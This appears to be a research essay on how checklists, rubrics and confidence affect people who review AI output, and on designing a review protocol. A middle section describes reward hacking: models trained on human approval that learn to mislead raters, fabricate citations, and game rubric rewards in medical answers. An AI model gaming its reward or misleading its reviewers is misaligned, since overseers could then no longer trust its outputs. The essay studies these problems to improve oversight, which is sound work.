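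The selected quotations work much like lateral reading because they bring in information from outside the text being judged. The full output is more like a completed checklist because the AI had already marked each claim as accurate or not, and it is easier to accept those marks than to check them again.

Warnings did not prevent this. A tutorial had told the raters that the AI could make mistakes, and an on-screen notice said that its information could be misleading. Paying for accuracy did not help much either. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still made errors by following it.

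In a later round, when the raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The accuracy of people without help on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of that rise may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

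Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by combining the AI's verdicts with the majority verdicts of people who saw evidence. The earlier combination, without evidence, reached 89.3%. Practice may explain some of this gain, because people who had taken part in previous rounds could join the evidence group. When both groups had practice, the figures were 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without.

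The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer systems make different mistakes. With a more accurate AI, raters would make fewer errors by copying its verdicts, but they would also have fewer chances to correct it.

Raters stated their confidence in every verdict on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues did not analyse these ratings. The largest experiments on people who check AI output therefore do not show whether raters who copied the AI's mistakes were also more confident in them.

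### How the wording of advice affects confidence

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of 98 people as they judged 40 factual claims, 14 of them true. Participants gave a verdict and said whether they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. They could then ask for advice and change both answers.

The researchers wrote the advice by hand from Wikipedia evidence, imitating eight ways an AI might phrase it. One version stated the key facts directly, another explained them step by step, and a third asked questions instead of giving answers. Some versions were deliberately misleading, left out a crucial fact or included absurd details.

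Average accuracy rose from 56% to 72% after advice. The step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by about 22 points. Advice with absurd details raised it by about 18, perhaps because it still contained the useful fact and the absurd details made people read carefully. The questions did not improve accuracy, although people spent 18 seconds longer on each claim than with direct advice.

Confidence rose with all eight versions, including the questions. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the shoe company ASICS, participants were asked how Nike and ASICS were connected. The question might remind someone that Knight co-founded Nike, but it gives little help to anyone who didn't already know. General reminders on diagnostic checklists have the same limitation.

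People were also poor judges of which advice helped them. The version they liked most added loosely related background to the relevant fact, and it did not significantly improve accuracy.

The versions can be compared only roughly, because each used a different set of five claims, and some sets may have been easier to correct than others. Participants also decided when to ask for advice, which they did for 77% of the claims. The study had no control group that reconsidered claims without advice, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from answering the same question twice.

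## What happens when an AI is trained to satisfy the checklist?

The checklist can stop working, because training that rewards an AI for showing the signs reviewers look for may make those signs as common in faulty answers as in sound ones. Reviewers who still rely on them will then be overconfident. In an early experiment with human raters, training an AI to win human approval led the raters to accept more wrong answers, though critics found serious flaws in part of the experiment. In experiments from 2026, models scored higher on a rubric while getting worse by other measures, but AI models did the grading. Making the criteria more specific or changing them reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

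### From ratings to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare an AI's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The AI then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model can score far more answers than people could, but its scores reflect the raters' habits. If raters tend to approve answers that cite a source, the reward model will tend to give those answers higher scores.

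Developers can also turn a rubric into a reward. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. Typically, the AI writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

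In both methods, the reward only approximates quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random error. For example, the judge might favor answers that are long or that include assurances of their own quality. Training raises the total score, and if exploiting a bias is easier than improving the answer, much of the increase may come from the bias. Researchers call this reward hacking.

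### How a cue loses its value

Suppose 70 of every 100 answers are sound, and 90% of the sound answers cite a source, compared with 40% of the faulty ones. Then 63 sound answers and 12 faulty ones cite a source, so an answer that cites a source has an 84% chance of being sound (63 out of 75). A rater who is 84% confident in such answers is well calibrated.

Suppose developers train the AI on her approvals. Adding a source is easier than correcting a fault, so in the worst case the AI learns to include a source in 90% of its faulty answers without correcting any of the faults.

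| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers that cite a source | 90% | 90% |
| Faulty answers that cite a source | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that an answer with a source is sound | 84% | 70% |
| Chance that an answer without a source is sound | 28% | 70% |
| Answers approved, if she approves every answer with a source | 75% | 90% |
| Verdicts right under that rule | 81% | 66% |

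The cue's likelihood ratio has fallen to 1, so the presence of a source is no longer evidence of correctness. If she keeps her old habit, she is still 84% confident but right only 70% of the time, so she is 14 points overconfident. She would now make fewer mistakes by approving everything. Yet approvals have risen from 75% to 90%, so the company may believe its AI has improved.

Her confidence would be justified again if training had also raised the share of sound answers to 84%. A rise in approvals therefore can't show whether training has improved the answers or only their appearance.

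Fake citations may be a real-world example. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some from before and some from after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before that training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate by 48 percentage points more in the trained versions than in the raw ones.

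Naboulsi also built a simple automated scorer that used only surface features of the citations and had no information about whether the cited works existed. It rated the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The trained models may just be better at following instructions, including instructions to supply citations they don't have. Someone would have to vary the reward during training to settle the question.

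### Training towards human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. Paid raters then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

For the stories, 35 raters saw the model's choice between two answers and its argument for that choice, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question, and the other imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The model was rewarded for passing the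 two easiest tests of each program, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

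The outputs were hardly more correct after training. For programs, the raters' hit rate fell from about 70% to 52%. In the first column, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The raters did worse with the trained model despite trying at least as hard. They used the full three minutes on the stories from both models, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. One program that passed all of a rater's tests passed only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program for the same problem. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so raters relied more on tests. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself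 less.

Raters used a scale with steps of 25 percentage points to report how confident they were that each output was correct. After the AI was trained, they approved more wrong story answers with 100% confidence and more wrong programs with 75% confidence. The exact size of the overconfidence gap can't be determined from these ratings, because the bonus scheme discouraged raters from answering 50%.

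Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models gave correct outputs more often, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from a flawed reward and not from training itself.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far the result applies to ordinary training. They found that the original study's code cut each story to 482 tokens (word fragments), although the stories averaged about 5,000, so in most cases the model lacked the information it needed to determine the right answer. The reward models were not given the story, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

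They then reran the general-reward version with full stories and a model that could read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose with the reward. When they cut the stories again in the new set-up, accuracy was much lower, but it still did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text alone does not explain the original result.

Wen's team replied that cutting long texts is common, and that a reward model that isn't given the story resembles raters who have no time to check it. That defence is reasonable for rushed raters, but it means the story experiment tested unusually poor supervision. The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. They did not repeat any of the human ratings, and they accept that training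 on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

The raters had no checklist in any of these experiments. But the programmers' habit of running a few simple tests was much like using one, and it failed after training had rewarded programs for passing such tests.

### Rubrics as rewards

Training with rubric rewards can improve a model's performance. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which rubric rewards outperformed rewards based on simple rating scales, with relative gains of up to 31% on a medical benchmark and 7% on a science exam. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used rubric rewards to train a small model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6.

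AI judges awarded those scores using rubrics that people had written or checked, so the model might have learned to please such judges. But that would not easily explain why its accuracy on short questions with known answers also rose, from 58.0% to 61.3%, when the rubric training had used only long questions.

The results have been worse for medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model with rubrics and graded it on two sets of criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and the training had not used. An AI judge applied both sets, and two AI judges with no rubric also preferred the answers the model gave before this training.

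The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The researchers attribute the problem to scoring answers by a weighted sum of criteria. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets nine of them scores 90%, even if the tenth was to call an ambulance. To test the incentive directly, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item from the rubric, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

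*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Three leading AI models compared a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with rubrics. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

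About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. A human reviewer whose checklist mostly lists things a good answer should contain will tend to miss the same problems, though Mahmoud and colleagues tested only AI judges.

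Some shortcuts are cruder. *OPD Before RL* (2026) tells its judge to give no credit to answers that merely declare themselves complete, repeat a criterion's keywords, or promise an analysis they never provide.

Rubric training does not always lead to gaming, however. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it also lowered scores on the unused criteria by 11 points in science and 7 points in general dialogue, but raised them by 16 points in writing. The researchers could not fully explain the increase in writing.

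### Specific, changing and hidden criteria

These rubrics may have been too vague, too predictable or too visible, but the available tests of that objection all used AI graders.

More specific criteria do help. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric over 500 steps of training. A single general rubric barely changed the average score, from 54.7 to 54.8. Rubrics that an AI wrote for each question raised it to 55.6, and rubrics based on a web search about the question raised it to 56.7.

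A specific criterion can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues asked eleven AI models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents contained no trials of prevention. One generated rubric gave full marks on that point for "0.0%", treating missing evidence as proof of no effect. Another AI, told to exploit the rubric, gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer explaining that the documents contained no such figure scored 36.

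Across 150 such questions, the attacker could exploit between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. On 45 especially hard questions, it could exploit at least 36% of each model's rubrics. It could exploit none of the 45 rubrics that Qin and colleagues based on a correct statement of what the evidence allowed. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the share of their rubrics that the attacker could exploit on these hard questions from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%.

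The exact rates are uncertain. When Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 attacks and changed only the AI that checked them for dishonesty, the share that succeeded ranged from 33% to 76%. The attacker could also read the rubric, so the benchmark measures which loopholes exist, not how often an AI finds them in ordinary training.

How a rubric combines its criteria matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the medical criteria word for word but sorted them into groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The trained model then scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Making the answers 42% shorter raised the score only from 26.0 to 27.1.

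Changing the criteria during training has had modest effects. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed some of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no shortcut would raise the score every time. A stronger AI judge, not used in training, scored the quality of the answers. With a fixed rubric in science, quality peaked early and then fell by 21.5 points, while the training judge's scores kept rising. With about half the criteria removed at each step, quality fell by 16.4 points. The removed criteria returned in later steps, so a shortcut still raised the score about half the time.

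New criteria can also be added during training. While DR Tulu was being trained, an AI compared the model's latest answers and added criteria to reward the strengths it noticed and penalise shortcuts, such as copying retrieved text word for word to earn citation credit. This raised the average score by up to two points over fixed rubrics. But a new criterion can penalise a shortcut only after the shortcut has appeared and the AI writing the criteria has recognised it. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes gaps in a rubric, where no criterion covers a new shortcut, from criteria that can be exploited. Adding criteria fills gaps but doesn't repair exploitable ones, which is why *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training begins.

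A better judge gives less undeserved credit. In the medical training by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak judge increasingly gave credit by mistake. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of its newly awarded credits early in training and 65% later. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Yet the untrained model was still preferred on 78.4% of questions to the model trained with the strong judge. That judge applied the rubric fairly well, but the rubric left out too much.

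Checks on the result are harder to fake. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that combines rubric scores with a test of whether the code works, so code that only looks right earns nothing. But most advice and research can't be tested by running it.

Hiding the criteria from a model does not stop it from learning to game them if they still determine its reward. The model in Mahmoud's experiments saw only the questions during training, never the rubrics, and Wen's model never saw the raters' tests. In both cases, training still favoured whatever scored well.

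Criteria kept out of the reward altogether are more useful because they can expose gaming. In the medical experiment, the rubric score alone would have looked like a modest success, but the physicians' criteria left out of the reward revealed the 28-point fall. Such criteria would gradually become worse at exposing gaming if developers trained on them or repeatedly chose the version of the model that scored best on them.

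## How should a review or feedback protocol use a checklist?

A review protocol should use a short checklist based on the model's own past faults, with steps that direct reviewers to evidence outside the report they are judging. The organisation should rely on the checklist only after a randomised test shows that it helps reviewers tell faulty reports from sound ones. It can add a second check when reviewers are unsure, but should not skip one because they are confident. No published study appears to have tested such a protocol in full, so much of the design rests on research from other fields.

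Suppose an AI company has a frontier model that writes research reports, each with code, results and references. Reviewers approve each report or flag it for a specialist, and the company uses some of their ratings to train its next model. The table sets out the company's protocol. "Tested" means researchers have tried the step on people judging AI outputs, and "inferred" means the evidence comes from another field.

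| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Let software check whatever it can | Inferred, from mathematics and programming |
| Build the list from past faults and keep the items that separate faulty reports from sound ones | Inferred, from medical scoring rules |
| Send reviewers to outside evidence | Tested, with mixed results |
| Train reviewers on sound reports with harmless flaws as well as on faulty ones | Partly tested, on images |
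| Offer the answer "fault not on this list" | Untested, though a similar question did not help doctors |
| Ask for the final verdict after the items | Inferred, from hiring and the marking of essays |
| Run a randomised test with known answers before relying on the list | Inferred, from experiments on other lists |
| Choose reports for a second check by risk and at random, as well as by confidence | Untested |

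### What software can check

The company first uses machines for every check they can settle. If a report contains a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, the company runs the checker. A reviewer with a checklist would add nothing to that result, but she still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the report, because the checker will also pass a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

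Software can also rerun the report's code and compare the output with the numbers in the text. Reviewers need the checklist to judge whether the experiment answers the question and whether the conclusion goes beyond the results, which software cannot determine.

### Choosing the items

The company builds its list from faults it has observed. If it instead asked a manager or an AI what a good report should contain, it could get the wrong criteria. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI-written rubrics picked the better answer only 61% of the time.

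Suppose specialists have studied 300 old reports in depth and found a serious fault in 100 of them. Reviewers who do not know these findings go through all 300 reports and tick every candidate item they notice. The results below are invented.

| Candidate item | Faulty reports | Sound reports | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure in the text differs from the saved results | 30 of 100 | 4 of 200 | 15 (5 to 41) |
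| A cited source does not support the claim | 36 of 100 | 18 of 200 | 4 (2.4 to 6.7) |
| The report does not discuss its limitations | 20 of 100 | 32 of 200 | 1.25 (0.8 to 2.1) |
| The wording is repetitive | 45 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.2) |

The company keeps the items about figures and sources and drops the other two. A reviewer learns almost nothing about whether a report is faulty by checking that it discusses its limitations, though discussing them is good practice. Since software can compare figures with saved results, the company moves the figures item to the automatic checks, which shortens the reviewer's list.

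Even checklists written by experts often include items that fail to separate good work from bad. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. For some tasks, they scored each piece against an expert's rubric. The researchers had told the AI to write at three levels of quality, but when they compared the scores for different levels on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

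An item may look excellent in one set of reports partly by luck, so the company should estimate its ratio again on fresh reports. If reviewers nearly always tick two items together, the checklist needs only one of them. A rare but dangerous fault, such as an undisclosed change to a safety test, should stay on the list even if the company has seen it only twice and cannot estimate a ratio. The company has to repeat this work for each new model, especially if it trains models on the reviewers' verdicts, since training can make a good item worthless.

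Stiell's team chose the items in the Ottawa ankle rules in much the same way. Nobody appears to have published a checklist for reviewing AI research whose items were chosen this way.

### Outside evidence, training and missing faults

How the company words an item also matters. A reviewer can answer "Are the citations convincing?" by reading only the report, where the model controls everything she sees. A better item is "Open two of the cited sources, chosen at random, and find the passage that supports the claim", because it requires her to check evidence outside the report. She should search for the sources herself, since a link or quotation in the report could be invented or selective.

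The evidence for this step is encouraging but mixed. Quotations from a web search helped Jain's raters at first, but the benefit was no longer clear once they had more practice. If the company also uses an AI reviewer, it should hide the AI's verdict until the human reviewer has recorded her own, so she does not copy its mistakes.

Reviewers should train on both faulty reports and sound ones with harmless flaws, such as a clumsy paragraph, a dead link or an unusual but valid statistical test. In the image studies, people who had studied only fakes became more suspicious of real faces. Reviewers who train only on faulty reports may likewise learn to treat harmless flaws as signs that a report is wrong.

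No list covers every fault, so the form includes the answer "fault not on this list" and a space to describe the fault. Offering this answer may not help much by itself, since physicians in Sakamoto's study usually failed to notice that the right diagnosis was missing from a list, even when asked directly. The company therefore includes unlisted faults in the training reports, so that reviewers get used to that answer being correct. It also reads the descriptions regularly and considers adding faults that several reviewers describe to the next version of the list.

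### Should the overall verdict come before or after the items?

A reviewer who gives her verdict before seeing the checklist records what she thinks without its influence, including anything she has noticed that the list omits. But once she has given a verdict, she may tick the items to match it.

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* argues for delaying overall judgment, because people form an impression quickly, revise it slowly and interpret ambiguous facts to fit it. The article's main example comes from the Israeli army, where Daniel Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores on six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted later performance better than the old overall ratings had. An intuitive rating that interviewers gave after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average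 gave the best predictions.

That result supports making an overall judgement at the end, but it does not isolate the effect of order. The old ratings came from unstructured interviews, and no group gave an intuitive rating first and then scored the six traits.

*Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) reports a randomised test of itemised ratings in which 256 people, mostly students, chose the best of 12 job applicants. On a scale where random choice scores 2 and a perfect choice scores 3, people who had read only a short job advertisement averaged 2.13, and people with a full job description averaged 2.24. A third group worked out which criteria mattered, rated every applicant on six of them and saw the average. This group scored 2.40 but spent about 19 minutes reading the applications, compared with 11 for the people who had seen only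 the advertisement. Within the third group, people who followed their own ratings more closely chose better.

The researchers had used the same six criteria to decide which applicants were best, so the experiment shows how itemised ratings work when every item is relevant. A company reviewing research reports will not have such a perfect list.

Itemised ratings can also make people more consistent. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) found that, in four of six sessions, people who rated conference talks on five criteria agreed with each other more than people who gave one overall rating. But people tend to dislike rating items separately. *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) found that participants preferred to give a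 single overall rating, even though their separate ratings followed the relevant cues more closely. Reviewers may therefore fill in the items carelessly unless the company checks their ratings.

Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, varied the order in which teachers gave overall and trait scores to 257 school essays. The teachers scored the essays from 1 to 6, both overall and on six traits.

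| | Overall score | Average of the six trait scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score first | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| Trait scores first | 3.00 | 3.11 |
| Separate teachers for each kind of score | 2.79 | 2.81 |

Singer and LeMahieu conclude that teachers should give the overall score first, because it then matches the score they give when they have no traits to consider. But only six teachers scored the traits first, and they may simply have been lenient. Their trait scores were higher than those of the teachers who scored only traits, although both groups began with the same task. In both orders, the overall score was about 0.1 below the average of the trait scores, so the order does not seem to have changed how the two were related. The study also had no correct scores for comparison, so it could not show which order was more accurate.

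*JudgmentBench* gives a reason to keep an overall judgement. The lawyers' overall choices between two pieces matched the intended order of quality 67% of the time, compared with 54% for their rubric scores and 50% for guessing. Choosing between two pieces took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one piece with the rubric took 4.7. However, the better pieces were usually longer. In a follow-up with 300 comparisons, the researchers reversed which piece was longer and estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. If that holds for all the pairs, their choices would have been right only about 56% of the time without help from length. The lawyers also saw two pieces at once when they chose, but one at a time when they used the rubric.

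There is therefore little evidence on whether reviewers should reach a verdict before or after using the checklist. The company asks for the final verdict after the items and lets reviewers give one that doesn't match their ticks if they explain why. On a randomly chosen fifth of the reports, reviewers also record a quick verdict before they see the list. An early verdict doesn't necessarily prevent later correction. Sibbald's cardiology fellows read each heart tracing in their usual way before using a checklist, and still corrected some of their errors with it. Where the company knows the right answer, it can count how many errors reviewers corrected and how many they introduced when using the list. It can also check whether final verdicts are worse when reviewers have to give an early one.

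### Testing the list before relying on it

Before adopting the checklist, the company runs a seeded test, mixing reports with known answers into the reviewers' work. It randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without the checklist. If it can run a third group, it gives that group an equally long list of useless items to find out whether ticking boxes raises confidence by itself.

Most of the faulty reports should contain real faults from the model's past work, because faults planted for a test may be unusually easy to spot. The faulty and sound reports should be about equally long and polished, or reviewers could do well by judging length. The test should include some faults that the checklist doesn't cover, and the company should report the hit rate for those separately. Otherwise it would be testing a checklist that covers every fault.

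For each group, the company reports the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d′ (discrimination), c (the threshold), and mean confidence alongside mean accuracy. It also compares confidence in right and wrong verdicts. It decides in advance what it will do with the results:

- If d′ rises and the overconfidence gap does not widen, it adopts the list.
- If only c changes, it drops the list and tells reviewers to flag more or fewer reports, which takes less of their time.
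- If only confidence rises, it drops the list.

Small tests cannot support these decisions. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 70%. The number of faulty reports that each group must judge is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 350.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. Detecting a rise of five points, closer to what the deepfake lists produced, would take about 1,470 faulty reports per group.

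The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but one reviewer's judgements tend to resemble each other because some reviewers are sharper or more suspicious than others. If each reviewer judges 20 faulty reports and the correlation between her judgements is 0.05, the company has to multiply the number of judgements by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. It then needs about 690 judgements of faulty reports per group, from 35 reviewers. It should also draw the reports from a large pool, because results from the same 20 faults might not apply to any others.

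Even this test could miss an improvement in discrimination. If false alarms stay at 20%, the same rise in hits increases d′ by 0.27. To detect that increase with 80% power, each group must judge about 790 faulty and 790 sound reports, because the false-alarm rate also has a margin of error. These numbers don't include any correction for correlated judgements. A company that cannot run a test this large should not treat an inconclusive result as proof that the list is harmless.

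### When faults are rare

Most reports from a good model may be sound. Suppose only 10 in 1,000 have a serious fault, and a checklist changes reviewers' verdicts as much as advice with reminders did in Bray's face experiment.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught | Sound reports flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 52% | 32% | 5.2 | 317 | 1.6% |
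| With the list | 69% | 40% | 6.9 | 396 | 1.7% |
| With the list, but the old threshold | 57% | 28% | 5.7 | 276 | 2.0% |

Reviewers using the list catch about two more faults but also flag nearly 80 more sound reports, or about 45 for each extra fault caught. The company may accept that if a missed fault could endanger people and a second check takes ten minutes, but probably not if each check takes a specialist two days.

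The bottom row shows what would happen if reviewers kept their new ability to tell faulty reports from sound ones but went back to their old threshold for flagging. They would catch slightly more faults than without the list and flag about 40 fewer sound reports. So the company could keep the list and ask reviewers to flag a report only if they tick two items or one especially strong item.

Reviewers' thresholds also depend on how often they meet a fault. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) showed people 100 short videos of faces and told them after each one whether they were right. People caught 73% of the fakes when half the videos were fake, but a separate group caught only 55% when a fifth were. d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but c was much higher in the second, which means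 that group could still tell the videos apart but was more reluctant to call one fake. Reviewers might be even more reluctant if only one item in a hundred had a fault, though the experiment did not test a rate that low.

Josephs and colleagues also report that the majority verdict on each video held up well, at 82% correct compared with 84% when half the videos were fake. The 82% is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a fifth of those videos were fake, someone who called every one real would have been right 80% of the time.

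A checklist that makes reviewers more suspicious could therefore do harm in a test with many faults but help in daily work, where reviewers have grown too trusting. To find out, the company has to measure the hit rate and c under realistic conditions, but at one fault per 100 reports, each group would need to review 35,000 reports to encounter 350 faults. A practical compromise is to measure d′ in a test where half the reports are faulty, then add enough known faults to daily work to raise the rate to about 5%. Each group would then encounter 350 faults in 7,000 reports. The added faults might also keep reviewers alert, but nobody appears to have tested this with research reports.

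### Using the ratings to train a model

When the company pools ratings to train a reward model, reviewers' individual errors tend to cancel out, but their shared errors do not. If every reviewer uses a checklist that omits a certain fault, the reward model will learn to overlook it.

Many reward models learn from comparisons. If a share p of reviewers prefers report A to report B, the model gives A a reward that is higher by ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Suppose 70% of reviewers prefer a faulty report to a sound one because the faulty report passes every item on the checklist. Its reward will be 0.85 higher, and asking another thousand reviewers with the same checklist would make that figure more precise but would not correct the error. The lawyers' preferences in *JudgmentBench* could similarly teach a reward model to favour length.

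Giving more weight to confident reviewers can make the verdict less accurate if a checklist has inflated their confidence. Suppose six reviewers prefer the sound report with 60% confidence, and four prefer the faulty one with 90% confidence because they ticked every box. The sound report wins a simple majority vote, but multiplying each vote by the reviewer's confidence produces a tie.

| Weight of each reviewer | Total for the sound report | Total for the faulty report | Reward advantage of the sound report |
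|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 4 | +0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Confidence above a 50% guess | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.98 |

The reward model learns the right preference with equal weights but the opposite preference with the strongest confidence weighting. The figures in this example are invented, and no experiment appears to have measured how much a checklist's effect on confidence distorts a reward model. But this reversal would only require four of the reviewers to be overconfident for the same reason.

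Weighting ratings by confidence helps when confident reviewers are right more often, which the company can check in the seeded test. If confident reviewers are not right more often, the company should weight reviewers equally or by their accuracy on reports with known answers. Weighting by accuracy does not remove errors that reviewers share either. To catch those errors, the company needs some ratings from people who use a different checklist or none. Where the two groups disagree, it should ask a specialist to decide before the ratings are used in training.

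### When confidence may decide what gets a second check

Specialists have time to recheck only some verdicts. Rechecking those that reviewers feel least sure about, the obvious choice, works only if the errors are concentrated there. In the following invented example, reviewers give 1,000 verdicts and specialists correct every error among the 200 with the lowest confidence.

| | Without the list | With the list |
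|---|---|---|
| Errors before the second check | 100 | 80 |
| Error rate among the 200 least confident verdicts | 25% | 10% |
| Errors that specialists correct | 50 | 20 |
| Errors that remain | 50 | 60 |

Reviewers make fewer errors with the list, but more errors remain at the end because the reviewers' confidence now poorly indicates where the errors are. Something similar may have happened with Kämmer's medical students. Their confidence was a less reliable indicator of their errors when the list contained the right diagnosis, though that difference could be due to chance.

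The company should also recheck a fixed share of verdicts, those with the lowest confidence, instead of all verdicts below a fixed confidence level. If the checklist makes everyone ten points more confident, a rule to recheck verdicts below 70% will send fewer reports to specialists, but a rule to recheck the least confident fifth will send the same reports as before.

A protocol may use reviewers' confidence to help choose which reports get a second check if the seeded test shows that the least confident fifth of verdicts contains far more than a fifth of the errors. This should hold with the checklist in use, and for approvals alone, since a wrongly approved report gets no other check. It should also hold for faults missing from the checklist, because reviewers are most likely to miss those while believing they have checked thoroughly.

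Even then, a specialist should check some reports however sure the reviewer feels, including those that could lead to a dangerous decision, those on which the software and the reviewer disagree, and a random sample of confident approvals. The random sample cannot replace the seeded test when faults are rare. In the earlier example with the list, reviewers approve about 600 reports, three of them faulty. A specialist who rechecked 100 of those approvals would find no faulty reports nearly 60% of the time.

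A confident reviewer also shouldn't have the last word when someone disagrees with her. In another experiment by Josephs and colleagues, 298 people judged videos, saw advice from what they thought was an AI, and could then change their answers. The advice was always right. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to change their answers (a correlation of −0.39 after allowing for accuracy), while their initial accuracy made no difference. Confidence and accuracy were closely related, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, if a checklist makes reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, it may also make them harder to correct.

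### What the EU's AI Act asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
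- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

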